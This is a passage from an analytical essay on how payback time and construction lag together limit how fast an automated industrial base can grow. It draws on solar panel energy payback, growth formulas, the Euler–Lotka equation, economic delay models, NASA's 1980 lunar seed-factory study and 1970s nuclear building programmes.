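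Measuring payback in primary energy also makes a panel's payback time depend on the efficiency of the local grid. A panel that takes 3,000 kWh of primary energy to make and delivers 1,000 kWh of electricity a year has a payback time of 0.9 years where the grid is 30 percent efficient and 1.8 years where it is 60 percent efficient. Sunlight does affect output, but some of the threefold gap between India and Canada may come from converting electricity to primary energy.

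The factories that make silicon, wafers, cells and panels directly use only part of the energy. Based on the consumption figures that Stucki and colleagues list, these factories use roughly 275 kWh of electricity per kilowatt of monocrystalline panels, about half of it to purify the silicon. A European rooftop system generates that much per kilowatt in a little over three months. Most of the remaining energy goes into heat and other parts of the system, such as glass, aluminium, mountings and inverters, which convert the panels' output for the grid.

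Published payback times also include some energy that a growing base would not need for years. NREL counts the energy for 30 years of operation and for eventual disposal. Stucki and colleagues assume that panels last 30 years and inverters 15, so each system needs a second inverter halfway through its life. By then, a base that doubled every two years would be about 180 times as large and could easily supply the replacement. On the other hand, a grid-connected rooftop system relies on other power stations at night, so an economy that ran on solar power alone would also have to build storage, which would lengthen the payback.

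Payback times may already have fallen further. Götz, Deuber and colleagues (2026), in *Life Cycle Inventories of Photovoltaic Systems*, published new data from assessments of 83 factories on the materials and energy used to make panels. From these data, Stucki (2026), in *IEA-PVPS Task 12 Life Cycle Inventories and Analysis of PV Systems*, puts the emissions of a silicon rooftop system in central Europe at 19.7 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kWh, compared with 35.8 grams in the 2024 study. But emissions can fall because manufacturers use cleaner electricity, even if they don't use less of it. In the new data, making cells takes 17 to 20 kWh of electricity per square meter, about twice the earlier figure, so the fall in emissions does not imply an equal fall in payback time.

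Fraunhofer ISE found that, over 24 years, the energy payback time of solar photovoltaics fell by 12.8 percent each time cumulative production doubled. If that trend continued, halving the payback time would take about five more doublings. The silicon needed per watt fell from about 16 grams in 2004 to 2 grams in 2024.

### Running hours, wear and durability

A plant that runs for more hours produces more each year but takes no more to build. If the 100 imagined factories double their hours, their yearly output rises from enough to build 150 factories to enough for 300, and their running inputs rise from 70 to 140. If wear stays at 10, the surplus rises from 70 to 150 and the payback time falls from 17 months to eight. The payback time more than halves because output and running inputs double but wear doesn't. If wear doubles too, the surplus is 140 and the payback time is about eight and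 a half months.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates the effect of longer hours for the whole US economy. The estimate accounts for the cost of robots and computing but not for construction lags. It still includes the capital that serves human workers, so its growth rates are lower than those in the sector table.

| Running hours | Maximum growth rate (per year) | Whole-system payback |
|---|---|---|
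| As at present | 0.56 | 1.8 years |
| Full capacity during present shifts | 0.72 | 1.4 years |
| Around the clock, with realistic downtime | 0.79 | 1.3 years |
| Every hour of the week, with no downtime | 1.26 | 0.8 years |

Making full use of existing shifts helps more than adding night shifts, perhaps because many of the most capital-heavy plants, such as steelworks, already run at night. The last row is a theoretical limit. Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two rows. Robots could change tools and do maintenance faster than people, but furnaces would still need to cool and cutting tools would still wear out.

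These estimates assume that equipment wears out at the same yearly rate however hard it works. The assumption is reasonable for buildings and pipelines, which mostly decay through weather and corrosion, but not for machines with moving parts. Binder estimates that if all wear rose in proportion to output, the maximum growth rate would be about 2.5 percentage points lower with round-the-clock operation and about 9 points lower with no downtime. An error in the other direction comes from official depreciation figures, which include machines that firms retire because better ones have appeared. Such retirements would not happen in a calculation that holds technology fixed.

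Equipment that takes fewer goods to build can have a shorter payback time even if it wears out sooner. Suppose a durable machine takes 100 units of goods to build and loses 5 percent of its value a year, while a light one takes 60 units and loses 20 percent. Each produces 80 units a year after subtracting running inputs but before subtracting replacement. The durable machine needs 5 units a year for replacement, which leaves 75 and gives a payback time of 16 months. The light one needs 12, which leaves 68 and gives a payback time of under 11 months.

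At an interest rate of 5 percent, the durable machine is still cheaper, costing 10 units a year in interest and wear against 15 for the light one. The light machine becomes cheaper when the rate passes 17.5 percent. Present rates are far below that, so it makes sense for companies to buy equipment that lasts for decades. In an economy that doubled every year, a 30-year machine would be a negligible part of the capital stock for most of its life, because the economy would grow about a billionfold before the machine wore out.

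It is uncertain how far engineers could cut the capital in equipment. The third part of Binder's series finds that cuts of 10 to 20 percent would add little wear, but larger cuts would add more and eventually reach physical limits. Binder considers a uniform 10 percent cut conservative and is unsure whether the larger cuts are achievable.

Solar panels show why the savings could be large for some products. In the panel that Fraunhofer ISE describes, glass makes up 67.5 percent of the mass, the aluminium frame 12.7 percent, and the silicon in the solar cells only 2.7 percent. Much of the glass and aluminium is there to protect the cells outdoors for decades. Binder's series includes a design for a thin plastic panel that lasts one year and would, on paper, repay its energy in days. But silicon takes far more energy per kilogram to produce than glass, so removing most of a conventional panel's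 mass would not eliminate most of the energy needed to make it. The design also replaces the silicon cells with thinner ones that no manufacturer yet produces at scale.

Short-lived equipment has another disadvantage that payback time leaves out. An industrial base that replaces a fifth of its machines every year has to start four times as many replacements as one of the same size that replaces a twentieth. If each machine takes six months to build, the first base has four times as many unfinished replacements at any moment.

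## How lag and payback combine in one growth rate

Construction lag lowers the growth rate below 1/P because some of the base's output is always in the pipeline of unfinished plants. The size of the reduction depends on how long construction takes relative to the payback time, and on when during construction the materials go in.

The simplest case is a base with one kind of plant, which makes everything needed to build more of the same. Real bases contain goods with different lags, but one kind of plant is enough to show how the two limits interact. Each plant has a whole-system payback time of P years and takes L years to build. In this first version, plants never wear out and all of the surplus goes into new plants, so a base of K plants produces enough goods for K/P new plants a year.

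### All materials on the first day

Suppose builders commit all the materials for a plant on the day they start, and the plant opens L years later. The plants that open today are the ones the base could afford L years ago, when it was smaller. If the base grows at a steady rate g, it was smaller by a factor of e^(-gL). For each plant it has now, it therefore adds e^(-gL)/P plants a year, and this must equal g:

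g = e^(-gL) / P

The growth rate appears on both sides of the equation because the faster a base grows, the smaller it was when it started the plants it finishes today. Suppose payback time and build time are both one year. The equation can be solved by repeated guessing, starting with g = 1, the rate with no lag. A base growing at that rate was 37 percent of its present size a year ago, which supports growth of only 0.37. A base growing at 0.37 was 69 percent of its present size, which supports 0.69. The guesses alternate between too high and too low by shrinking amounts and settle at 0.567. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses the same kind of repeated guessing to solve its version with 400 industries.

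There is also a direct solution. Multiplying both sides by L·e^(gL) gives gL·e^(gL) = L/P. The Lambert W function solves equations of this form: for a positive number x, W(x) is the number w for which w·e^w = x. The natural logarithm does the same job for the simpler equation e^w = x. So gL = W(L/P), and

g = W(L/P) / L

Spreadsheets and calculators can compute W numerically. W(1) is 0.567, W(10) is 1.75 and W(100) is 3.39, so W rises more and more slowly, like a logarithm.

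The factor e^(gL) works like interest. At an interest rate of 5 percent, waiting two years adds about 10 percent to the cost of a plant. In a base growing at 0.8 a year, the goods in that plant could have multiplied fivefold in that time. Binder notes that capital costs measured in money already include some interest for the construction period, so a payback time calculated from them counts a little of the lag twice. Strictly, the exponent should use the growth rate minus the interest rate, but he ignores the difference because the growth rates he finds are much higher than 5 percent.

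### Even spending

Now suppose that builders put the same amount of material into a plant every week until it opens. An unfinished plant then absorbs 1/L of a plant's worth of goods a year. The K working plants supply K/P, so they can keep K·L/P plants under construction at any time. In L years all of those plants will be open, and no plant that builders start after today will be. Over one build time, the base therefore grows from K to K + K·L/P, which multiplies it by 1 + L/P. Since steady growth multiplies it by e^(gL) over the same period,

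g = ln(1 + L/P) / L

If payback time and build time are both one year, there is one unfinished plant for every working one. A year later, all the unfinished plants have opened, and the number of working plants has doubled.

The doubling times below are calculations from the two formulas, not estimates for any real economy.

| Payback time P (years) | Build time L (years) | Doubling time, up-front spending (years) | Doubling time, even spending (years) |
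|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.22 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.63 | 1.26 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 0.25 (Plant A) | 3 | 1.12 | 0.81 |
| 3 (Plant B) | 0.25 | 2.25 | 2.16 |

Large American projects are close to the even case, although commissioning would move them some way towards the up-front column.

Binder's shortcut, which amounts to putting half the build time into the up-front formula, works well when the build time is not much longer than the payback time. When P and L are both one year, it gives a doubling time of 0.99 years, against the exact 1.00. With the payback time cut to 0.1 years, it gives 0.26 against 0.29. The shortcut's doubling time is always slightly too short because it treats all materials as waiting half the build time. The first materials wait longer and the last wait less, and in a growing base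 the longer waits slow growth more than the shorter waits speed it up.

### The two plants

Plant A takes three years to build and has a payback time of three months, while Plant B takes three months to build and has a payback time of three years. If we start with one plant of either type, the second opens after 39 months. By then, the first Plant A has produced enough for a new copy every three months, so 12 more are under construction. No more copies of Plant B are under construction, because the first one is only three months into producing enough for its next copy.

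After 78 months there are 16 of Plant A and four of Plant B. After 117 months there are 134 and eight. Plant A multiplies faster because a working plant can start more copies while the first copy is still under construction, but it cannot start a copy until it has produced the goods for it.

The formulas describe a larger base, in which plants pool their output and builders can start a new plant almost continuously. A hundred copies of Plant B together produce enough to build another every 11 days, so goods don't pile up for three years before anyone uses them. With up-front spending, pooling shortens Plant B's long-run doubling time from about 37 months to 27. Plant A gains little, because its goods never wait more than three months, and it doubles every 13 months. With even spending, Plant A doubles every 10 months and Plant B every 26.

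With spending spread evenly over construction, the base can double in 10 months even though each plant takes 36 months to build. The construction manager who doubted Plant A would be right that no plant opens less than three years after it is started. But the plants opening this month were started when the base was one-thirteenth of its present size, and there are now 12 unfinished plants for every working one.

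If spending is spread evenly over the build time L, the capital base doubles in less than L whenever the payback time P is shorter than L, and in L when the two are equal. If all the spending comes up front, the base doubles within L only if L is more than about 1.4 times P.

### Short lags add to the payback time

When the base grows only a little during a build, e^(-gL) is close to 1 - gL. Putting this into the up-front equation gives g ≈ 1/(P + L). Even spending leads to the same result with L/2 in place of L. In both cases, therefore,

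T ≈ 0.69 × (P + effective lag)

A month of effective lag then slows growth as much as a month of payback. For a plant with a one-year payback and a three-month build with even spending, the rule gives a doubling time of 0.780 years, and the exact formula gives 0.777 years.

With up-front spending, the rule gives a doubling time of 27 months for both plants, because payback plus lag (P + L) is 39 months for each. That is right for Plant B but twice the true figure for Plant A. Any error makes growth look too slow, because the rule overstates the effect of long lags. Its predictions of fast growth are therefore safe, but its predictions of slow growth may be wrong.

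### Very short paybacks

Without a construction lag, cutting the payback time to a tenth would also cut the doubling time to a tenth. With a one-year build and spending spread evenly over it, cutting the payback time from 0.1 years to 0.01 cuts the doubling time only from 0.29 years to 0.15. Cutting the payback time again to 0.001 years, so that each plant produces as much as it took to build in about nine hours, reduces the doubling time to 0.10 years.

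In each build time L, the industrial base multiplies by 1 + L/P, where P is the payback time. Multiplying that factor by ten adds only about 3.3 doublings per build, whatever its starting size. Payback time therefore affects the growth rate through a logarithm, while build time also determines how often the multiplication happens. If engineers cut every build from a year to six weeks and shortened every payback time in the same proportion, the doubling time would shrink in that proportion too.

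In the third part of his series, Binder uses the up-front equation as a toy model to explain why construction lags slow growth more in his faster scenarios. When the lag is short compared with the doubling time, growth is close to the no-lag rate. When the lag is comparable to the doubling time or longer, it becomes the main limit on growth, and better production methods raise the growth rate only logarithmically.

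This is correct for extreme cases, but the change between them is gradual, and the lag does not yet dominate when it is only comparable to the payback time. If the payback time P and the lag L are both one year, the lag is 82 percent of the doubling time, yet cutting P by 10 percent still shortens the doubling time more than cutting L by 10 percent.

### Which cut helps more

If every build and every payback took 10 percent less time, the doubling time would also fall by 10 percent, because everything would happen in the same order but faster. With up-front spending, a small percentage cut in lag contributes gL/(1 + gL) of the combined gain, and the same percentage cut in payback time contributes the rest. The shares are equal when gL = 1, which happens when L is e times P, or about 2.7P. A given percentage cut in lag helps more than the same cut in payback time only when L is above that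 threshold. With even spending, the threshold rises to about 3.9P, because most of the materials are tied up for only part of the build.

Plant A's build time is 12 times its payback time, well past both points. With up-front spending, a 1 percent cut in build time shortens its doubling time by 0.65 percent, and a 1 percent cut in payback time shortens it by 0.35 percent. For Plant B the figures are 0.07 and 0.93 percent, so faster construction would hardly shorten its doubling time.

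These shares also help to decide when rushing construction is worthwhile. Suppose a rushed project takes half as long but uses 50 percent more goods. A plant with a two-year build and a one-year payback would then have a one-year build and an 18-month payback. If spending is spread evenly over the build, its doubling time rises from 1.26 years to 1.36, so the rush slows growth. The same rush would cut Plant A's doubling time from 9.7 months to 7.8.

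### Adding wear

So far P has meant payback after replacing worn-out capital. With a lag, replacement needs separate treatment, because replacements take time to build too. Let d be the share of working plants that wear out each year, and let P₀ be the payback time before wear. With up-front spending, the base must open enough plants to cover both growth and wear, so the equation becomes

(g + d)·e^(gL) = 1/P₀

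The 100 factories from the opening example produce enough, after covering their running inputs, to build 80 new ones a year, and 10 of the 100 wear out each year. P₀ is therefore 1.25 years and d is 0.1 a year. With no lag, the factories grow at a rate of 0.7 a year and double in 12 months. If each factory took a year to build and needed all its materials at the start, they would grow at 0.42 a year and double in 19.6 months.

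Subtracting wear first, then putting the net payback of 17 months into the formula without wear, gives a doubling time of 18.6 months. This is too short because work on next year's replacements has to start this year. The base will be 53 percent larger by next year, so replacing a tenth of it takes goods equal to 15 percent of the present base. If spending is spread evenly over the construction period, the equation is (g + d)·(e^(gL) - 1)/(gL) = 1/P₀, and the factories double in 16.2 months.

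At zero growth the lag drops out of both equations, leaving d = 1/P₀. A base therefore grows as long as its plants, on average, produce more than went into them before they wear out. A long construction lag can make that growth very slow but cannot stop it. If the 100 factories each took ten years to build, with all materials committed at the start, the base would still double every five and a half years.

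The timing of plant failures also affects the doubling time. Suppose that P₀ and L are both one year, spending is up-front, and plants last 20 years on average. If a constant 5 percent of plants fail each year, the doubling time is 1.29 years. If every plant fails at exactly 20 years, the doubling time is 1.22 years, the same to two decimal places as if plants lasted forever, because a base growing this fast contains hardly any 20-year-old plants. Binder's estimates use constant yearly depreciation rates, so they probably overstate replacement for any equipment that wears out at a predictable age.

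### Reinvesting only part of the surplus

If people consume some of the surplus and reinvest a share s, each plant takes 1/s times as long to supply the goods for a copy. Replacing 1/P with s/P in the formulas accounts for this. Without a lag, reinvesting only half the surplus makes the doubling time twice as long.

Consuming part of the output slows growth less when there is a construction lag. Assuming even spending, reinvesting only half nearly doubles Plant B's doubling time, from 26 months to 51, but raises Plant A's only from 9.7 months to 12.8. Plant A's owners could consume half of its output beyond running needs, and their capital would still grow much faster than Plant B's would with no consumption.

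*The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates the reinvested share of surplus with the Ramsey model, a standard account of how much a society should save. When people care almost as much about future consumption as about present consumption, the model gives a share of roughly 1/η, where η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people consume more. Estimates of η range from about 1 to 2, so the share could be from about half to all of the surplus. The same model sets growth at about 1/η of its maximum. With a construction lag, reaching that growth rate takes a smaller share than 1/η. For example, if P and L are both one year and spending is spread evenly over the lag, a base can grow at half its maximum rate by reinvesting 41 percent of its surplus.

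A lag also weakens the pressure to keep up with rivals. Binder imagines two countries of equal size that could each grow at 0.8 a year. He says that if one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first has twice the production of the second after two years. If 0.8 is the rate without a lag, this works out to 1.7 years. With a one-year build and spending spread evenly over it, the same steady gap in reinvestment takes 2.8 years to produce that lead. The argument that competition would force high reinvestment still holds, but the pressure builds more slowly.

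### The same equation in population biology

Ecologists face the same problem when they use the age at which animals mature and how often they breed to estimate how fast a population grows. The Euler–Lotka equation, which Alfred Lotka published in its continuous form in 1911, covers only females. For each age, it multiplies the chance that a female survives to that age by the number of daughters she bears per year at that age and by a discount factor, e^(-g × age). The growth rate is the value of g at which these products add up to 1 over a whole lifetime.

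Suppose that every female survives to maturity at age α, then bears m daughters a year and dies at a rate of d a year. Adding up the terms from age α onwards gives m·e^(-gα)/(g + d). Setting this equal to 1 gives

(g + d)·e^(gα) = m

This is the up-front equation with wear, with maturation age in place of build time and the birth rate in place of 1/P₀. Plant A corresponds to an animal that matures at three years and then bears four daughters a year, and Plant B to one that matures at three months and then bears a daughter every three years. Both animals have their first daughter at 39 months on average, but the first animal's population grows twice as fast.

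The comparison with animal reproduction is exact only for up-front spending, because the plant then takes nothing more from its parent once construction has begun, much like an egg after it is laid. Spending spread evenly over construction is closer to raising young that need feeding until they mature. Abandoned projects correspond to offspring that die before they can breed. If one plant in ten absorbs all its materials but never opens, growth is the same as if the payback time were 11 percent longer.

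*An age structured demographic theory of technological change* (Mercure, 2013) applies Lotka's equation to industrial capital to explain how quickly new technologies spread. It assumes that capital starts wearing out when a firm invests in it, not when the plant opens. For the 100 factories with a one-year build, that assumption lengthens the doubling time from 19.6 months to 21.3. It could suit machines that rust in storage, but it probably overstates wear for most unfinished plants.

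Mercure also approximates the time scale of growth. When construction is short compared with payback, he finds that it is the sum of the two times, which agrees with the rule for short lags. When construction is much longer than payback, he concludes that it is the construction time alone. For Plant A, this would mean a growth rate of one-third a year and a doubling time of 25 months, but solving his equation exactly, without wear, gives 13 months. He derived the second approximation for cases where the growth rate times the construction time is about 1, and it understates growth when payback is much shorter than construction.

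In his remaining case, a long construction time stops growth. This can happen in his equation only because unfinished capital wears out. Even then, the stock of 100 factories would stop growing only if each factory took about 21 years to build, more than twice its average life.

### Delays in economic models

Economists have studied investment delays since at least 1935, when Michał Kalecki used the gap between ordering equipment and receiving it to explain business cycles. His delay appears in later models that also include growth. *Bifurcations in economic growth model with distributed time delay transformed to ODE* (2020) describes a model by Krawiec and Szydłowski in which current additions to capital depend on past income. The modeller sets the growth rate in advance as a constant, so the delay can affect swings around the trend, but the model cannot show how much a longer construction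 time would slow the trend.

The growth rate does depend on the lag in a model that Bambi published in 2008. *Optimal Control in Infinite Dimensional Spaces and Economic Modeling* (2025) presents it as an AK model, in which output is a fixed multiple A of capital, except that capital produces nothing until a fixed time after the investment. If nobody consumes anything, the model's growth equation is the up-front equation, with 1/P equal to A minus the depreciation rate. This is the shortcut of subtracting wear first, which gives 18.6 months for the 100 factories.

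Erdil and Besiroglu use a smoother delay to test whether slow investment could prevent explosive growth after automation. In their model, the capital that arrives each year is a weighted average of past spending, with the most recent spending weighted most heavily. If M is the average delay, the growth rate is

g = (√(1 + 4M/P) - 1) / (2M)

When the average delay equals the payback time, growth is about 62 percent of the no-lag rate. The up-front formula gives 57 percent for the same average delay, so the two models barely differ here. With an average delay of one year, they differ a great deal when payback is short.

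| Payback time (years) | Doubling time with Erdil and Besiroglu's smooth delay (years) | Up-front spending, one-year build (years) | Even spending, two-year build (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | 1.22 | 1.26 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.26 |

In the smooth model, some of each investment starts producing almost at once. A base with a very short payback can then grow mainly through that early part, and the logarithmic limit disappears. This might describe an order for a thousand separate trucks, which can start work one by one, but a steel mill produces nothing until its last essential part is in place. The model therefore understates the effect of lag on such plants when their paybacks are short.

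Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that they can safely ignore investment delays because their estimates of productivity and saving are much more uncertain. They assume a payback time of 18 months if all output is reinvested, and they think the average delay is probably a few years. With a three-year delay, their formula halves the growth rate from 0.67 to 0.33 per year. At this payback time, the choice of model matters less than the length of the delay.

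That reduction could change their answer to whether growth would exceed 30 percent a year. If the economy reinvested half its output, their model would give growth of 40 percent a year with no delay and 23 percent with a three-year delay. With a delay of 14.6 months, the average wait between work and completion on large American construction projects, it would give 29 percent.

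## Whether build time sets a minimum doubling time

It can seem obvious that an industrial base cannot double faster than it can build a plant. The argument is short:

1. A base grows only by opening new plants.
2. Each new plant takes the build time L.
3. Therefore, the base cannot double in less than L.

An industrial base can double in less than L, even though growth requires new plants and each takes L to build. The build time only means that any plant opening within the next L must already be under construction. For example, a base with 100 working plants and 400 unfinished ones can double before a plant begun today opens.

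The argument also needs the premise that an industrial base never has more unfinished plants than working ones. If spending on each plant is spread evenly over its construction and all returns are reinvested, this is true only if payback takes at least as long as construction.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate in a footnote that a fruit fly population could double in about a day, even though a fly takes seven days to develop from egg to adult, because a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. The Euler–Lotka equation gives a doubling time of 1.1 days if half the eggs are female and no flies die. At that rate, there are nearly 80 immature flies for every adult.

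### Starting with nothing under construction

Suppose a base has 100 working plants and nothing under construction. Plants take a year to build and have a payback time of three months, and builders spread the materials evenly over the year. The 100 plants produce enough for 400 new ones a year, so builders start 400 on the first day. No new plants open until the end of the year, when all 400 open at once. The base then has 500 plants, which can supply another 2,000 over the next year. After two years it has 2,500, 25 times the original number.

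If each plant instead needs all its materials on the first day of construction, builders can't start 400 at once. They start them one by one over the first year, as materials become available, and the plants open one by one over the second year.

| Time since the start | Working plants, even spending | Working plants, up-front spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 year | 500 | 100 |
| 2 years | 2,500 | 500 |
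| 3 years | 12,500 | 1,700 |

With even spending, the first doubling takes 12 months, but the base grows fivefold every year, so it doubles every 5.2 months on average. With up-front spending, the base reaches 200 plants after 15 months, and later doublings settle at about seven months each. Build time therefore sets a minimum for the first doubling if no plants are under construction at the start, but not for later doublings.

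The yearly jumps in the even-spending case occur only because every plant takes exactly a year to build. If some took 10 months and others 14, the openings would gradually spread out until the base grew smoothly.

Just before rapid growth begins, an ordinary economy has few plants under construction. If it grows at 3 percent a year and plants take a year to build, it has about three unfinished plants for every 100 working ones, not counting replacements. Fast growth with the payback and build times in this example would need 400 unfinished plants per 100 working ones.

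### A three-year mine

A reader of Davidson and Hadshar's note objected in the comments that mines take too long to open for robots to double every year. The reader wrote that even with established technology, a new mine needs more than a decade of exploration and feasibility studies, 1.8 years of planning and permits, and 2.6 years of construction and start-up. One of the note's authors replied that a mine that takes three years to open would not force a three-year doubling time, because robots could double every year while the number of mines grew eightfold every three years.

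The arithmetic in the reply is correct, but long construction increases the amount of goods needed for growth. If mines double every year and take three years to build, seven are under construction for each one working. With even spending, each unfinished mine absorbs a third of its materials a year, so the seven take 2.33 mines' worth of goods a year. If mines opened instantly, the same growth would take 0.69 mines' worth a year. A three-year build therefore makes each mine take about 3.4 times as many goods, counting the growth those goods could have produced elsewhere while tied up in construction. If builders had to commit all the materials on the first day, the factor would be eight.

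If AI drove up interest rates to match the economy's growth rate, an investor who borrowed to finance a mine would face the same factor of 3.4.

How much this slows the whole base depends on how much of its capital is in mines. The author replies that mines cost much less than other manufacturing capital. The table shows how the doubling time changes when only the mines have a long lag and everything else has an effective lag of three months. It assumes that the whole-system payback is one year and that mines account for a tenth of the goods.

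| Lag on the mines | Doubling time of the whole base (years) |
|---|---|
| Three months, like everything else | 0.85 |
| Three-year build with even spending | 0.98 |
| Three-year effective lag | 1.15 |

In the slowest case, the base still doubles in 14 months, even though every input to a mine is tied up for three years and the mines absorb 37 percent of all output instead of 10 percent. If everything in the base had a three-year effective lag, it would double in about two years.

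Exploration is a more serious problem than construction. If exploring a site takes ten years and construction takes another three, yearly doubling requires geologists to be working on more than 8,000 future mines for every open mine. Even if exploring a site uses only 1 percent of the goods needed to build a mine, exploration would use enough goods each year to build about 8.2 mines for every open mine, more than three times as much as construction would use.

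Leaving planning out of build time does no harm at ordinary growth rates. But a base that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in a decade. A planning expense that is small relative to the base at the end of that decade is large relative to the base at the start, when the money is spent. Doubling every year would also require much faster exploration or more output from known deposits. Suitable deposits might still run out, however early planning began.

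### When build time does set a limit

Build time is a strict minimum for doubling time if each working plant can build only one copy of itself at a time. This could happen if assembling a copy requires the plant's only heavy crane for the whole build. The number of plants can then at most double in each build period, however much the plants produce.

If each plant can have n copies under construction at once, the base can multiply by 1 + n in each build time. The engineering paper *Are self replicating machines feasible* uses this rule to calculate that self-copying machines would reach a thousand copies in under seven generations and a million in under 13. These figures match two offspring per machine per generation. With one offspring each, reaching a thousand copies would take ten generations.

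| Copies each plant can have under construction | Growth in one build time | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | L |
| 2 | 3-fold | 0.63 L |
| 3 | 4-fold | 0.50 L |
| 7 | 8-fold | 0.33 L |

Large plants can also be a problem for a small industrial base because they must be built whole. If a base with one steel mill needs 50 percent more steel, it must either build a second mill and leave half of it idle, or wait. A base with 100 mills can build 50 more. The problem is therefore worst for a single seed factory, which is meant to grow into a full industrial base, and it shrinks as the base grows.

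A shortage of sites has a more lasting effect. Suppose a base of 100 plants has room for only 100 construction projects at a time, and each takes two years. It can open at most 50 plants a year, so the first doubling takes two years, the second four and the third eight. Building twice as fast would halve all of these times, because each site would become free sooner. If the limit were instead 50 new projects a year, faster construction would let the first plants open sooner but would not raise the number that open each year.

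Sometimes engineers have to learn from one generation of plants before they can design the next. Suppose plants take a year to build and have a payback time of three months, and engineers need to watch each generation run for six months before starting another. A generation then takes 18 months, but the number of plants still grows at least fivefold in that time, doubling in less than eight months on average. The need to learn limits a decade to six or seven generations of designs, but it limits growth in the number of plants less.

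The construction delay is much more harmful if each new design has to begin with a single prototype. Two successive prototypes, each needing a year of construction and six months of testing, would postpone any large expansion by three years.

### NASA's self-replicating lunar factory

The best-known seed factory design illustrates several of these limits. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) reports on a 1980 NASA summer study that proposed landing a 100-ton seed on the Moon. The seed would contain mining robots, chemical plants, workshops and solar cells, and would copy itself using lunar soil.

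The engineering section of the study, *Feasibility*, allows one working year to unpack and set up the seed. The factory then makes 100 tons of its own components a year, which gives a payback time of one year. The team chose this figure as a trial value and then checked whether the design was consistent with it. The estimated mass of a factory that could work this fast ranged from 63 to 146 tons, so the payback time is only a rough guess.

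In the study, if each factory spends a year building its own copy, the number of factories doubles every year and reaches 512 after ten working years, including the setup year. If all the factories instead work together on one copy at a time, each copy opens sooner and can then help build the next. The study's table gives 12,367 factories for this method. The payback time is the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the shorter lag.

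The figure of 12,367 is too high. The study's formula, which Freitas and Zachary (1981) also use, allows half a year for building the second factory, a third of a year for the third, and so on. But only one factory exists to build the second, so that takes a full year. Two factories then build the third in half a year. Correcting this reduces the total to about 4,550.

| Method | Factories after ten working years |
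|---|---|
| Each factory builds its own copy | 512 |
| All factories build each copy together, corrected | About 4,550 |
| No lag at all | About 8,100 |
| All factories build each copy together, as published | 12,367 |

The published figure is higher than a factory with a one-year payback could achieve, even if every part was put to use as soon as it was made.

The corrected figure still assumes that any number of factories can usefully work on one copy. By the end of the ten years, 4,550 factories working together would have to finish each copy in less than two hours. Each factory has five paving robots, which weigh about 2.4 tons each and melt soil into a platform of basalt slabs. One team needs a working year to pave the site, which is 120 meters across. If all the teams worked on the same site, there would be two robots on every square meter. Well before that point, adding machines would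 stop shortening the build.

*Feasibility* also describes two plans for a field of factories in which each factory makes three copies of itself and then switches to other products. In one plan, each factory builds its three copies at the same time, and the field has 40 factories after three generations. In the other, each factory builds them one after another, and the field has 326 after nine cycles. If a factory needs a year to produce the materials for one copy, it needs three years to produce the materials for three, so both plans take nine years. Building one at a time then gives about eight times as many factories, because the early copies can start building their own copies while the later ones are under construction. Building several factories at once speeds up growth only if the existing factories produce materials faster than a single build can use them.

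Space could run out too. The study cites a geometrical argument that factories packed side by side can multiply exponentially only for as many generations as each has sides. After that, only the factories at the edge have room to expand, and the total grows with the square of time. A field of factories that took ten years to reach its present size would need about four more years to double, and longer for the next doubling. The study answers that factories in the middle could keep contributing by sending materials outwards.

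Imported parts could similarly limit the number of copies. Earlier studies of space manufacturing found that factories might make 90 to 96 percent of what they needed and import the rest, such as microelectronics and ball bearings. If 4 percent of each 100-ton copy had to come from Earth, rockets that delivered 40 tons a year would allow only ten copies a year, even if build time and payback time were shorter.

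The study's claim that output could reach about a million tons a year in "just 10 years" also needs correcting, because these are working years. The table counts two calendar years for each working year, presumably because the factory runs on sunlight and the Moon is dark half the time. With the corrected count of factories, output after 20 calendar years would be about 455,000 tons a year.

### Nuclear building programmes

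In the 1970s, researchers argued about how much energy a rapidly growing fleet of nuclear power stations would supply. *Non-nuclear futures* (Lovins and Price, 1976) includes a part by Price titled "Dynamic energy analysis and nuclear power". Dynamic analysis follows a whole building programme over time, including stations that absorb energy but do not yet produce any.

Suppose a power station takes six years to build, using energy at a constant rate, and then takes one year to generate as much energy as its construction used. This is an own-good payback because it counts only energy, the good the station produces. The share of the fleet's output that goes into building new stations depends on how fast the fleet grows.

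| Fleet doubles every | Share of output needed if stations opened instantly | Share needed with a six-year build |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 7% | 9% |
| 5 years | 14% | 22% |
| 3 years | 23% | 50% |
| 2 years | 35% | 117% |

A fleet that doubles every two years grows eightfold during a six-year build, so it has seven unfinished stations for every working one. Each unfinished station uses a sixth of a working station's output while it is being built, so the seven together use more than the working station produces. The programme would need energy from elsewhere for as long as it kept growing at that rate, even though each station produces as much energy in a year as it took to build.

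Such a fleet could power its own growth with a doubling time as short as 2.1 years. This doubling time is much shorter than the six-year build, so build time does not set the minimum here either. But a building programme can double faster than its payback and build times would allow a self-sufficient base to grow, because governments can burn fossil fuel to supply the extra energy.

Even a programme that doesn't accelerate takes years to repay its energy. If builders start one station a year, by the time the first one opens they have used as much energy as a station produces in three years, and they keep using more. The programme doesn't break even until more than three and a half years after the first station opens. Calculations from the same period, made with a computer program from the UK Atomic Energy Authority, suggested that any meaningful investment in nuclear power would take at least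 four years from the first opening to break even.

A newsletter article from the British campaign group Scientists for Global Responsibility uses the delay to argue for renewable energy. Its example invests one borrowed unit of energy a year in turbines and reinvests everything they produce. The output doubles each year and reaches 1,023 units after ten years, which the article calls 50 times better than putting the same ten units into a nuclear station. The comparison is unfair because it reinvests the turbines' energy but not the reactor's. With the figures in the example above, a nuclear fleet that reinvested its output would eventually double every 2.1 years, which is slower than the turbines but still exponential growth.

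### Why the first doubling is slow

Energy output takes roughly four years to double the first time in Binder's series, but construction lag need not be the reason. He calculates that the first doubling would take 4.3 years even if new capital produced immediately, with plants working their present hours.

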